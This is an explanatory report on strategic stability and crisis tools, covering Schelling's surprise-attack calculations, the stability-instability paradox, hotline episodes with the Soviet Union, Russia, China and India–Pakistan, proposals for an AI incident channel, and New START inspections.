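# Strategic stability measures for fast, hard-to-attribute military capabilities

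## What strategic stability means and what its tools assume

Strategic stability is a condition in which rival states have little incentive to strike first in a crisis or to enter an arms race out of fear. The idea and many of the tools governments use to preserve it grew out of the nuclear confrontation between the United States and the Soviet Union. These tools include hotlines between leaders, advance notice of missile tests, inspections of bases, ways of working out who carried out an attack, and shared understandings about how far a fight may go. Their designers had missiles, bombers and uniformed armies in mind. Inspectors can count such forces, and it is usually clear which government owns them. States now also compete with malicious software, drones, covert sabotage and AI systems that act with little human direction. Some of these work within seconds, and some leave no clear trace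 of who was responsible.

### Deterrence, first strikes and second strikes

Deterrence means discouraging an attack by convincing the potential attacker that it would lose more than it could gain. Between nuclear powers, the expected loss comes from retaliation. A first strike is the attack that opens a nuclear war. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, use the term only for a large-scale nuclear attack on the opponent's homeland. The most dangerous kind targets the opponent's nuclear weapons, to leave few for retaliation. A second strike is retaliation with the weapons that survive, so deterrence depends more on how many weapons would still work after an attack than on how many a state owns.

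American planners took about a decade to absorb this. In the early 1950s Albert Wohlstetter, a RAND researcher, studied the bases of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the American nuclear bomber force. In a crisis the command planned to fly its bombers to overseas bases within Soviet reach and park them close together, near the fuel tanks. By Wohlstetter's estimate, at least three-quarters of the B-47 bombers sent overseas could be lost to an attack with 120 bombs, each with a yield of 40 kilotons, according to Michael Gerson's account in *Strategic Stability* (2013), which Gerson edited with Elbridge Colby. In 1953 the United States had 1,169 nuclear weapons to the Soviet Union's 120, but it was still vulnerable to a disarming strike. Wohlstetter wrote that deterrence "is not automatic" in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, the 1959 essay that made the problem widely known.

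Safer bases would take years to build. In the meantime, President Eisenhower planned to pre-empt a Soviet strike by getting the bombers into the air and attacking as soon as the Soviet Union appeared to be preparing one. Analysts then noticed that Soviet leaders had strong reason to adopt the same plan if their own forces were vulnerable, and that each side's readiness to strike first would give the other a reason to strike sooner.

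Crisis stability is the part of strategic stability that concerns this temptation. James Acton, a nuclear policy scholar with a chapter in Colby and Gerson's volume, calls a crisis stable when neither side has, or thinks it has, a reason to use nuclear weapons first out of fear that the other is about to do so. Arms-race stability exists when neither side feels driven to enlarge or improve its nuclear force out of fear that its rival might gain by going first in a future crisis. Acton's historical cases cover both kinds of stability. In October 1969, during a border conflict, the Chinese defence minister Lin Biao put nuclear forces on alert because he expected a Soviet nuclear attack. In 1962 Nikita Khrushchev decided to send missiles to Cuba, partly, in Acton's account, because he had learned that the United States had examined a first-strike plan the summer before. Every nuclear-armed state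 has spent years building mobile missiles, missile submarines or both, presumably in large part because such weapons are hard to find and destroy.

Fewer weapons do not always make for more stability. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960; 1980 edition), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a state that needs 100 surviving missiles to retaliate. Each missile an attacker fires has an even chance of destroying one of the state's missiles. If the state has 200 missiles, the attacker needs slightly more than 200. If it has 400, the attacker needs more than 800, and if it has 800, more than 2,400. Under a higher limit, a rival would therefore have to cheat on a much larger scale before a first strike became attractive. Schelling offered the calculation as a simplification and warned against treating it as a strong argument for arms races. It shows that a limit on weapons matters for its effect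 on the incentive to strike first.

### A disputed term

*Stability by Any Other Name* (2025), a study of how national readings of "strategic stability" differ, traces the first agreed US–Soviet use of the phrase to a joint statement of June 1990. The statement did not settle what the phrase covers. Acton reports that Edward Warner, who represented the US defence secretary in the talks on New START, a US–Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, distinguished three meanings. In the narrowest, strategic stability means that no one has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build up a nuclear force. In a broader sense, it means the absence of armed conflict between nuclear-armed states, and in the broadest, a region or a world in which states live in harmony.

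Acton argues for a definition narrower than any of these, limited to changes in nuclear posture that stem from fear of the other side's first use, because different motives call for different remedies. Safer weapons, better warning and better communication can help if a state might fire because it fears a disarming strike. They do little if a weak state might fire because it is losing a conventional (non-nuclear) war, where the remedy lies in the conventional balance. A definition that covers all motives also obscures how these aims can conflict. Some American strategists want adversaries to worry about a disarming strike because they believe the worry makes them more cautious.

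Others consider the narrow definition too limited. Christopher Ford argues in *USIP's Clarion Call on Strategic Stability* that specialists created problems for themselves by focusing for so long on nuclear first strikes alone, when other things also keep rivals from sliding into full-scale war. C. Dale Walton and Colin Gray go further in their chapter of the Colby and Gerson volume, arguing that in a world with several great powers, military balances are only one part of stability, alongside economic, social and religious change. Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, keep nuclear use at the centre of the definition but include more of its possible causes. They define stability as a condition in which rivals deter each other and have no rational incentive to escalate to nuclear use during a conflict. Cyberattacks, precise conventional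 missiles or AI-assisted surveillance can all disturb that condition, even though none of them involves a nuclear weapon.

The narrow reading has a large advantage for judging hotlines, inspections and similar measures because it identifies a specific mechanism, and one can ask whether a given measure weakens that mechanism. Its drawback is that it excludes a great deal of hostile activity, so two rivals can count as strategically stable while doing each other serious harm.

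### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Schelling gave the classic description of the mechanism, first in a 1958 RAND paper, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, and then in the book. A householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, the householder may think that the burglar thinks so, and either may fire first to avoid being shot, even if neither wants to kill.

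A stripped-down version of the calculation shows what drives the choice. Suppose that striking first costs a state *a*, because even a successful attack brings some retaliation and ruin. Suffering the first blow costs *b*, which is larger. Peace costs nothing. Let *p* be the chance, as the state's leaders see it, that the rival is about to attack. If they wait, they pay *b* with probability *p* and otherwise pay nothing, so waiting costs *p* × *b* on average. Striking costs *a* whatever the rival intended. Waiting is therefore the better choice only while

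*p* × *b* < *a*, which is the same as *p* < *a*/*b*.

With *a* = 20 and *b* = 100, the limit is 0.2. Leaders who put the chance of attack at one in ten expect to lose 10 by waiting and 20 by striking, so they wait. At three in ten, they expect to lose 30 by waiting, so they strike, although they would still much rather have peace. Schelling's own general rule gives the same limit. It compares the odds of an attack with the loss from attacking by mistake (20) divided by the loss from mistakenly holding back (100 − 20 = 80). Odds of 20 to 80 are a probability of 0.2.

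Hiding weapons changes both *a* and *b*. If the rival keeps its missiles on submarines that nobody can find, a first strike no longer disarms it, and *a* rises. At *a* = 60, the limit rises from 0.2 to 0.6, so leaders can tolerate far more suspicion before striking looks sensible. Hiding one's own weapons lowers *b*, because a rival's first strike does less damage to one's power to retaliate. It also gives the rival less to gain from attacking, which should lower *p*. Once *a* equals *b*, striking first has no advantage, and only certainty of an attack could justify it. Schelling concluded from this that the US Navy had to search hard for ways to detect Soviet submarines, even though the country had reason to hope that the search would fail.

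Better warning mainly affects *p*. A reliable sensor network stops leaders from mistaking an exercise for an attack, and it may also lower *b* by giving bombers time to leave their bases. Having less time has the opposite effect on both. Fewer forces escape, so *b* rises. At *b* = 200, the limit in the example drops to 0.1. A false alarm that raises *p* to 0.3 may be harmless if officers have an hour to check it and lower the estimate, but not if leaders must decide in five minutes. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the US Navy, made this case for missile submarines in 1958. According to Gerson, he thought the greatest benefit of forces that could survive a surprise attack might be to "gain time to think in periods of tension".

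Schelling also found, to his surprise, that mutual fear between calculating players does not feed on itself in a gradual spiral. He gave each of two players a known probability of attacking for no good reason, through madness or accident, and asked whether each side's worry about the other's worry would multiply these risks. In his main example, a player attacks if the other's probability of attacking exceeds 0.5. When both probabilities are 0.2, the worry adds nothing to the risk and both players hold back. If one player's probability rises to 0.8, the outcome jumps to war, because the other attacks in self-defence and the first, foreseeing this, attacks as well.

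A spiral does appear once fear makes each side more likely to attack by mistake. Any warning system can miss a real attack or mistake something harmless, such as a seagull, for an attacking aircraft. For a given budget, reducing one kind of error makes the other more likely. A frightened government will accept weaker evidence of an attack, and so becomes more likely to launch on a false alarm. Its rival notices and does the same. The Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko described such a case in April 1958, when he protested against American bomber flights over the Arctic. He pointed out that meteors produced false images on Soviet radars as well as American ones. If Soviet bombers took off in response, he said, the two fleets would sight each other over the ice and each would conclude that the other had begun a war.

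Schelling saw that rivals cannot easily solve this problem by agreeing to react more slowly, because each government will decide how much evidence to demand only when an emergency comes, and inspectors cannot observe that decision. Rivals have to bargain over things they can see, such as where missiles are deployed, or even help pay for each other's warning systems.

Critics have long objected that wars begin over politics, and that nobody launches missiles merely because the arithmetic has shifted. Wohlstetter came to reject the concept on these grounds, writing with Stephen Prowse in 1988. Acton replies that its defenders never claimed otherwise. The fear of going second matters when relations have already broken down, and it can then push a crisis that leaders might have survived into war. Trinkunas and Lin's objection seems harder to answer. They regard the assumption that leaders are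 rational as untenable, because people under severe time pressure fall back on mental shortcuts. Their objection counts against the model of a calm player who compares *p* with *a*/*b*, but it makes Schelling's version with a nervous player more relevant.

### The stability–instability paradox

Two rivals whose nuclear forces could each survive any first strike may feel safer fighting each other in smaller ways. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) defines this stability-instability paradox as the idea that steps that make nuclear war less likely, such as building a secure second-strike capability, make conventional wars more frequent. The British strategist Basil Liddell Hart stated the idea clearly in 1956. It later became associated with the American political scientist Glenn Snyder, who set out the logic in a 1965 essay without using the name. Snyder worried that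 a massive nuclear threat was easy to call as a bluff, which left the Soviet Union free for what he called "minor ventures" (quoted in Michael Krepon's *The Stability-Instability Paradox, Misperception, and Escalation Control in South Asia*).

The political scientist Robert Jervis, whom Acton quotes, warned that too much stability "could make the world safe for coercion and violence", though he doubted that arms control would ever succeed so completely. Even so, stability conflicts with the aim of protecting distant allies with nuclear threats, which requires a rival to believe that a small war could get out of hand. Francis Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, finds this conflict in Schelling's own work. In 1961, while developing the case for mutual restraint, Schelling sent President Kennedy a memo on the Berlin crisis recommending that any use of nuclear weapons serve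 mainly to raise the level of risk for the Soviet leadership, and only secondarily to destroy targets.

India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed since the 1990s, are the usual test case, and scholars disagree about what they show. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, considers it well demonstrated that tensions between the two grew once each had a nuclear deterrent. *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* (2005) accepts the paradox for the Cold War but denies that it explains South Asia, where Pakistan or its proxies made limited attacks and India declined to respond in kind. That is a fair point, because India had stronger conventional forces and should have felt free to hit back if it trusted the nuclear balance to hold. India has since become less restrained. The Fletcher Forum's *Why Does Crisis Stability Remain a Wild Goose Chase in South Asia?* lists its "surgical strikes"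 of 2016, the crisis of February 2019 and a 96-hour crisis in May 2025.

Trinkunas and Lin suggest that the war in Ukraine may be another instance, though they caution that it is too early to be sure. Russia has fought a large conventional war and Western states have supplied its opponent with advanced weapons, but neither side has used nuclear weapons. Yet fear of nuclear use also slowed American deliveries to Ukraine, so stability at the nuclear level gives states at most partial freedom to fight below it.

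### Fast, deniable and below the threshold

Snyder's logic concerned conventional fighting, but it applies at least as well to acts too small to count as war. A response threshold is the level of harm, or the type of act, at which a state will respond with force or another serious penalty. A sub-threshold operation is a hostile act that the attacker keeps below the level at which it expects the victim to use force. Dragging an anchor across another country's undersea cable is an example, because it does real damage but few governments would bomb a port in response.

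A capability is fast when its effects arrive before the victim's leaders can collect the facts, confer and decide. A missile submarine close to an enemy coast is fast because its missiles have a short distance to fly. Acton records that in August 1978, when two Soviet submarines came unusually near the American East Coast, the United States raised the alert level at five bomber bases and then dispersed aircraft from them.

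A capability is hard to attribute when its use leaves too little evidence to connect the act with a government. Attribution means establishing who carried out an act and who ordered it, well enough to act on the finding. A missile has a launch point that radar can trace, whereas a computer virus can arrive through computers in many countries or on a memory stick. The standard example of a hard-to-attribute capability is Stuxnet, the virus that sabotaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme and came to light in 2010. More than fifteen years later, Trinkunas and Lin still write of "allegations" that the United States and Israel worked together on it. Such uncertainty gives the attacker deniability, the ability to disclaim an act whether or not others believe the denial.

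Doubt about authorship also affects *p*. In a footnote, Schelling mentions work by Arthur Lee Burns on a third party that sets two rivals against each other through an act of "ambiguous authorship". Each rival then raises its estimate of the chance that the other is about to attack, even though neither has done anything.

### Five assumptions

The tools of strategic stability address different parts of this problem, but together they rest on five assumptions about how states and their forces behave.

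1. The victim can identify the author of an act. Retaliation needs a target, and so does a protest or a sanction. If the victim cannot name the attacker, the attacker has no cost to fear.

2. Each side can observe the capability that matters. New START let inspectors check missiles and bombers because these are large objects kept at known places. Schelling's stabilising bargains also depend on visible changes, such as basing each side's missiles farther from the other's, which would make them less accurate against sheltered weapons.

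3. Leaders have time to decide. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 is useful only if someone can read a message, believe it and reply before the next move.

4. What a state's forces do, its leaders ordered. On this assumption a government can read a rival's troop movements as a message, and can treat a promise from the rival's leader as a promise about what its forces will do next.

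5. Both sides recognise the same thresholds. The strategist Herman Kahn arranged the steps from minor crisis to all-out war as the rungs of a ladder. A state can use such a ladder to show restraint only if its rival would put the same act on roughly the same rung.

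## Crisis hotlines and why they go unanswered

A hotline is a standing communication link between governments or militaries for use in a crisis. Modern equipment carries a message in seconds, so almost all the delay in an exchange comes from people, before the message is sent and after it arrives.

### From event to reply

Suppose a naval base loses power and engineers find malicious code in the equipment that controls the local grid. They may need days to tell whether the outage was sabotage or a breakdown, whereas a radar operator can spot a missile launch within minutes. Their report then passes up through commanders and intelligence agencies to someone with the authority to contact a foreign government. Officials may disagree about whether to call at all. A call can reveal what they know and how they learned it, and an accusation that proves wrong will make their next message easier to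 dismiss.

If officials decide to send a message, they have to agree on the text. A question, a warning and a reassurance need different wording, and each ministry involved will want changes. Someone also has to translate it. On the link between Washington and Moscow, each government writes in its own language and the recipient translates. This preserves the sender's exact words, but the recipient's leaders must wait for the translation.

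The recipient then has to check where the message came from and whether it is true. Encryption and regular test messages can show that it came from the other government's terminal, but no equipment can show that it is true, so officials have to compare it with what their own sensors and spies report. They also have to judge whether the sender knows what its own forces are doing, since a defence minister may be unaware of an operation that an intelligence service is running. After these checks, leaders consult, settle on an answer and send it back through the same stages.

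An hour is quick for a hotline exchange. That is fast enough when a fleet needs a day to reach its position, but a ten-minute attack would be over before the exchange finished.

### The Moscow–Washington link

Slow communication during the Cuban missile crisis led to the first hotline. On 26 October 1962 Khrushchev sent Kennedy a long letter proposing a settlement, which took nearly twelve hours to reach Washington in full. A second, tougher letter arrived before Kennedy's advisers had answered the first. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, later recalled that his staff encoded telegrams by hand and gave them to a Western Union messenger who came by bicycle. Khrushchev announced his final acceptance over Radio Moscow on 28 October, partly to save time.

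The two governments signed a memorandum in Geneva on 20 June 1963, and the link opened on 30 August. It carried text rather than speech, although it is popularly imagined as a red telephone. Teletype machines, which print at one end what an operator types at the other, were connected by a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio route through Tangier in reserve. The designers chose text to "allow time to carefully read and then respond", according to *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026), an article on why China ignores such lines. Satellite circuits came into use in the 1970s and fax machines, which could send maps and charts, in the 1980s. A 2008 agreement moved the link to a secure computer network.

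The Washington–Moscow hotline had its first serious test in the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, when Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged about twenty messages. On 8 June Israeli aircraft and boats attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, off the Sinai coast. The US Navy launched aircraft towards it, and Soviet commanders might have taken this for the start of American intervention. About three hours after the attack began, Johnson told Kosygin that Israel had apparently hit the ship in error and that the aircraft were flying only to investigate. Kosygin replied the same day that he had passed the message to Egypt's president. Johnson could explain the event so quickly because Israel had already admitted responsibility to the American embassy. Soviet ships in the area could also watch what the aircraft did.

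The line also carried threats. On 10 June Kosygin warned that the Soviet Union might take action, including military action, if Israel did not halt its advance into Syria. Johnson answered that Washington was pressing Israel to stop. He also moved the Sixth Fleet closer to Syria, where Soviet ships were sure to notice, but did not mention this on the line.

During the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev used the hotline to complain that Israel was breaking a ceasefire. A day later, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, read Henry Kissinger a graver message over an ordinary telephone. It warned that the Soviet Union might act alone. The United States responded by raising the alert level of its forces worldwide. Leaders with a working hotline still chose other channels when it suited them, and they still used military movements to show that they meant what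 they wrote.

In the crises of 1967 and 1973, written explanations from leaders, sent over the hotline, helped each superpower interpret the other's moves. Both knew whose armies were fighting and feared that their own forces might join in. Caspar Weinberger, the US defence secretary, made a broader claim in 1983, calling the link "invaluable in major crises", as Freeman and McFarland note, but he was recommending improvements to it at the time and had reason to praise it.

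In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to supplement their hotline with Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, which opened the following year. Staff at the centers exchange factual notices, such as advance warnings of missile tests, in a standard format, so officials can handle routine matters without involving heads of government.

### Warnings about acts that Moscow denied

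In June 2013 Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin tried to adapt this machinery to computer networks by announcing three new links. One let the two countries' computer emergency teams exchange technical details of malicious software. Another let the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers exchange questions and notices about serious cyber incidents. The third was a secure voice line between the White House cybersecurity coordinator and a senior official of Russia's Security Council. The links depended on both governments wanting to clear up misunderstandings. Less than a year later Russia annexed Crimea, and Washington suspended much of the wider cooperation around them. Russian intelligence services kept breaking into American government systems, including the unclassified email of the White House and the State Department, and because these intrusions were deliberate, there was no misunderstanding to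 clear up.

The Obama administration sent the best-known message under the 2013 arrangement on 31 October 2016, eight days before the US presidential election. It used the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers to tell Moscow that it had detected malicious activity against American election systems from servers in Russia and would regard interference as unacceptable. Moscow confirmed receipt the next day, but its substantive reply, a denial, arrived only after the election.

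Americans disagreed about whether the warnings worked. Obama said in December 2016 that there had been no further tampering with the election process after he warned Putin in person in September. The Senate Intelligence Committee later concluded that Russia had continued to release stolen emails, run covert social media campaigns and target state voting systems until election day. By the end of October, much of the damage could not have been undone anyway, because WikiLeaks already had the stolen emails.

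In July 2024, parcels burst into flames at DHL freight centres in Leipzig and Birmingham, and another burned near Warsaw. Western officials came to believe that Russian military intelligence had sent them to test a way of getting fire bombs onto cargo aircraft, possibly on routes to the United States. American officials later told reporters that they had not known whether Putin had ordered the operation or even knew about it. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, and William Burns, the CIA director, therefore contacted senior Russian officials directly to make sure that Putin heard their warning. They said the United States would hold Russia responsible for enabling terrorism if a parcel caused mass casualties.

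Russia publicly denied any part in the plot. The parcel fires stopped, at least for a time, although other sabotage in Europe continued. The warning may have helped, but European police were arresting suspects in the same months and freight companies were tightening their checks. The warning had advantages over the 2016 message. It named a specific act that had not yet killed anyone and attached a penalty to its worst outcome, so the Russian leadership could still avoid the penalty by calling off its agents, without admitting guilt.

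### China's unanswered calls

On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the continental United States. The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, then tried to call his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, over a line the two militaries had agreed to set up in 2008. The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* reports that the call went unanswered. China's defence ministry explained that the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for talks. Ely Ratner, a senior Pentagon official, told senators "That's really dangerous" when they asked about crisis calls with China that week, according to Fortune (2023).

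It was one of several such episodes that Freeman and McFarland describe. After American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, Jiang Zemin refused for several days to take President Clinton's call, although the two countries had set up a presidential phone link the year before. After an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the US ambassador. In 2016 a Chinese ship's crew seized an American underwater drone, acknowledged radio requests for its return and then ignored them. When Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, neither Austin nor the most senior American military officer, General Mark Milley, could reach a Chinese counterpart.

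Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, partly attributes the unanswered calls to the Chinese chain of command. Information is supposed to flow down from the top, and lower officials have little authority to make decisions. Officials who speak directly to a foreign government also risk accusations of foreign influence. Nobody therefore wants to talk until the top leadership has consulted the relevant parts of the party and state, which, Freeman and McFarland write, "may take days if not longer". Pacific Forum (2022) also reports that senior officers of the People's Liberation Army, China's military, may speak to foreign militaries in a crisis only after civilian party leaders have approved their talking points. Adding another hotline would not speed up these consultations and approvals.

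Freeman and McFarland also describe reasons China may not want to talk at all. Chinese officials suspect that crisis lines make the American military bolder near China's coast, as a seatbelt might encourage a driver to speed. Some Chinese strategists see a crisis as a chance to show resolve and gain bargaining power, and think early reassurance would waste that chance. In 2021 Tan Kefei, a Chinese defence ministry spokesperson, said that Washington should not ask for a hotline while it "keeps boosting its military presence in the Asia-Pacific" (Carnegie Endowment, 2021). However, some Chinese scholars Carnegie consulted saw value in military exchanges.

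The chain of command explains why Beijing is slow to answer better than it explains why Beijing takes some calls and not others. In the autumn of 2020, before the American presidential election, Milley used the defence line to assure a Chinese counterpart that Donald Trump was not about to manufacture a crisis with China. That call went through under the same political system. Freeman and McFarland suggest that Chinese leaders welcomed it because they thought an American attack might be close. In the earlier calculation, the call could lower *p*, their estimate of the chance that a rival was about to strike. Austin's call about the balloon had no comparable benefit for them. Beijing had also already said the balloon was a civilian airship that had blown off course, and a conversation between defence ministers could only have made that story harder to maintain.

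China also uses hotlines selectively with its neighbours. The Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines* finds that Beijing has repeatedly avoided using its hotline with the Philippines but has agreed to set one up between its southern command and the Vietnamese navy. The foundation recommends that American planners treat China's use or neglect of a hotline as a sign of how much risk it is willing to take.

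Two Chinese scholars whom Freeman and McFarland cite see a deeper difference from the Cold War. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that the United States and the Soviet Union were roughly equal in military strength, whereas China is weaker and cannot safely be as open. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University says that Beijing puts building up its ability to retaliate, and keeping it secret, ahead of reassuring Washington. A state that relies on secrecy for its safety will be wary of explaining its actions over a hotline.

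### India and Pakistan, May 2025

India and Pakistan have had a hotline between their directors general of military operations since 1971, and officers normally use it every week. On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement and offered to take part in a neutral investigation. A week later the two generals spoke on the hotline about gunfire across the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, so the equipment worked and both sides were still answering.

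India bombed targets in Pakistan on 7 May. The Indian director general, Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, said that India tried to contact Pakistan afterwards to explain the strikes, but that Pakistan turned the request down and promised a severe response. Missile, drone and air attacks followed for three more days. At 15:35 Indian time on 10 May, the Pakistani director general called Ghai, and the two agreed to stop all firing at 17:00 and to speak again on 12 May. Within hours each side accused the other of violations, but the truce held.

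American and other foreign officials had spent days pressing India and Pakistan to stop fighting before the two militaries arranged the ceasefire over their hotline. The effect of that pressure is disputed. Trump took credit for the ceasefire, while India insists that the two militaries settled it directly. On either account, leaders had already decided to stop or were close to deciding when the hotline was used. The hotline let two officers whose orders their armies would obey set a precise time for thousands of soldiers to stop shooting. It did nothing to resolve the dispute over who was behind the Pahalgam killings.

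### Military channels agreed in 2026

The United States and Russia agreed on 5 February 2026 to restore a high-level military dialogue that had lapsed in 2021. AFP's *US, Russia agree to reestablish high-level military-to-military dialogue* (2026) reports that the Pentagon announced the agreement hours after New START, the two countries' last treaty limiting nuclear arsenals, expired. The agreement came out of talks in Abu Dhabi on ending the war in Ukraine. According to gCaptain's *US and Russia Reestablish Military Hotline After 3 Years of Silence* (2026), it gives General Alexus Grynkewich, who commands American forces in Europe, a direct line to General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the Russian general staff. The channel had been closed for more than four years, including during the invasion of Ukraine and the most serious fears of nuclear use since the Cold War, although the two militaries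 set up a narrower line in March 2022 to avoid accidental clashes.

Progress with China has been slower. In November 2025 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, said that he and the Chinese defence minister had agreed to set up channels to "deconflict and de-escalate any problems that arise", according to The Watch, a military journal. Freeman and McFarland compared the announcement to a ritual and expected little practical effect. Ten months later, at a summit in Washington, the two governments agreed to sign a memorandum of understanding on military crisis communication and to set up the AI incident channel. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the Chinese foreign ministry's statement as a single page with few details. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) quotes the official release, which promised a signature "as soon as possible".

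The governments do not appear to have announced by early December that they had signed the military memorandum. Officers from both militaries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November and discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate, according to the American account in Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). The Chinese spokesperson, describing the same meeting in Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026), spoke of avoiding "misunderstanding and miscalculation" but did not mention a signing. Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to map out an "action plan" for "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention the memorandum.

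Beijing may not be the cause of the delay. In a Russian news report, *The US and China Are Preparing a Memorandum to Prevent Military Incidents*, Dmitry Tserkovny (2026) relays a claim by unnamed sources of the *South China Morning Post* that divisions within the US administration were holding up the talks, though this evidence is thirdhand and thin. Even a signed memorandum would not solve the harder problem of getting calls answered. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, points out that the 2023 call failed on a line that both governments had already agreed to on paper, and worries that a future line for AI incidents could fall into the same disuse.

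### Knowing, admitting and being believed

A government that calls a hotline about a deniable act has to know what happened. In 1967 President Johnson knew within hours who had attacked the USS Liberty, because Israel admitted it. A state that finds malicious code in its power grid may need weeks or months to identify who put it there. The government it calls may not know any more than it does if a contractor, a proxy or a rogue unit was responsible.

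A government also has to be willing to admit its part in an incident, and deniable operations exist so that governments can avoid this. Moscow answered with denials in 2016 and 2024. Even an accident can be too embarrassing to report. On 9 March 2022, India fired a cruise missile into Pakistan by mistake. India had a working hotline, knew what had happened, and had good reason to prevent a misunderstanding with a nuclear-armed neighbour. It publicly acknowledged the launch two days later, and Pakistan complained that India had not used the hotline to warn it at once.

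Being believed is harder still. Suppose that an unexplained cyberattack leads a government to put the chance that its rival is about to strike at 0.3. As in the earlier example, it will strike first itself if that chance exceeds 0.2. The rival then sends a message calling the incident an accident. Suppose that an innocent rival would send such a message nine times in ten. If a rival preparing an attack would send it just as often, the message carries no information and the estimate stays at 0.3. If the attacker would send it only three times in ten, the estimate falls to

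(0.3 × 0.3) / (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.125,

which is low enough for the government to wait. In this example the message keeps the peace only if an attacker would send it less than about 53 per cent of the time.

A reassurance is therefore most useful when an attacker would find it awkward or damaging to give. Johnson's message about the *Liberty* was useful in this way because Soviet ships could see whether the American aircraft flew to the damaged ship or somewhere else. An attacker could easily make a bare statement that "we did not hack you," so it offers little reassurance.

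Tianjiao Jiang, a security scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, proposes a dedicated US–China military hotline for incidents involving AI, which could partly get around the first two difficulties. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that a government could use the line to say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation before the other side treated it as a deliberate attack. A government can say that an operation is under investigation without knowing who was responsible or admitting to anything, so it can send that message at the start of an inquiry, when the risk of a hasty response is greatest.

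Freeman and McFarland doubt that Beijing will use crisis lines as Washington hopes, but they see some promise in a text-only link. They draw on Christian Ruhl, a specialist in global risks, who proposes letting the recipient confirm that a message has arrived without formally replying. A junior officer in Beijing might be able to do that without waiting for the leadership, and the sender would know that someone had read the text. Chinese leaders would have to authorise such receipts in advance, and they have given no public sign that they will.

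Unofficial contacts can also carry messages when official channels are closed. Freeman and McFarland credit them with part of the success in 2020, because private exchanges had alerted the Pentagon to Chinese fears before Milley called. The Quincy Institute's manual *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis* (2026) comes out of a joint unofficial project with a Chinese foundation connected with the People's Liberation Army. The Defense Intelligence Agency and the US Pacific Command fund the project.

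A guilty government can also send a holding message, and use the delay to finish what it started or destroy evidence. Pakistan's offer of a neutral inquiry in April 2025 carried little weight in Delhi, partly because a Pakistani team had visited India after a 2016 attack on an air base and no convictions had followed. A sender can make its message more credible by giving the other side something to check, such as technical data from the affected computers, a halt to the suspicious activity or a fixed hour for the next report. These steps all take time, and Jiang also warns that automated cyber defences could strike back at one another before any person intervenes. The first hotline message would then describe an exchange that had already happened.

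## Notifications, inspections and rules for military encounters

Governments can prevent some of the misunderstandings that a hotline would otherwise have to resolve by agreeing in peacetime what they will show each other and how their forces will behave when they meet. Washington and Moscow relied on data exchanges backed by inspections, advance notice of exercises and launches, and rules for ships and aircraft operating close together. Such notices and rules are confidence-building measures, which are usually voluntary and increase transparency or ease communication between rivals without limiting their weapons. Inspections more often accompany treaties that do limit weapons.

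### Counting missiles under New START

New START came into force on 5 February 2011. It limited the United States and Russia to 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers each, carrying no more than 1,550 nuclear warheads, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. A separate limit of 800 covered both deployed and reserve launchers and bombers.

Under New START, the United States and Russia gave each other lists of their weapons twice a year, with numbers, locations and technical details. Between lists, they reported events such as the movement of a missile or a test flight. The U.S. State Department counted 43 types of notification. Inspectors checked the lists against the weapons. According to the department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012), each side could make ten visits a year to sites with deployed weapons and eight to sites with only non-deployed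 ones.

Under New START, inspectors visiting a missile base chose one missile at short notice and counted its warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design, but the inspectors still had to be able to count them, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

Checking one missile at a time sounds feeble, but the results add up. Suppose a state has secretly put extra warheads on 40 of its 400 missiles. A single random check has a 10 per cent chance of finding one of them. If all ten visits in a year go to missile bases, the chance that at least one succeeds is

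1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65,

and after two years it is 88 per cent. A state that overloaded only four missiles would probably escape, since the chance of discovery in a year falls to about 10 per cent, but it would gain very little.

Inspections stopped long before the treaty ended. Both governments paused them in March 2020 because of the pandemic. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Russia refused to let them resume in August 2022 and in November postponed a meeting of the commission that handled disputes. The United States declared Russia non-compliant in January 2023, and the next month Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in the treaty. The U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) calls the suspension "legally invalid". The United States then withheld its own data, including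 notices about the status and location of its forces and the measurements that missiles transmit during test flights, according to NTI's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*.

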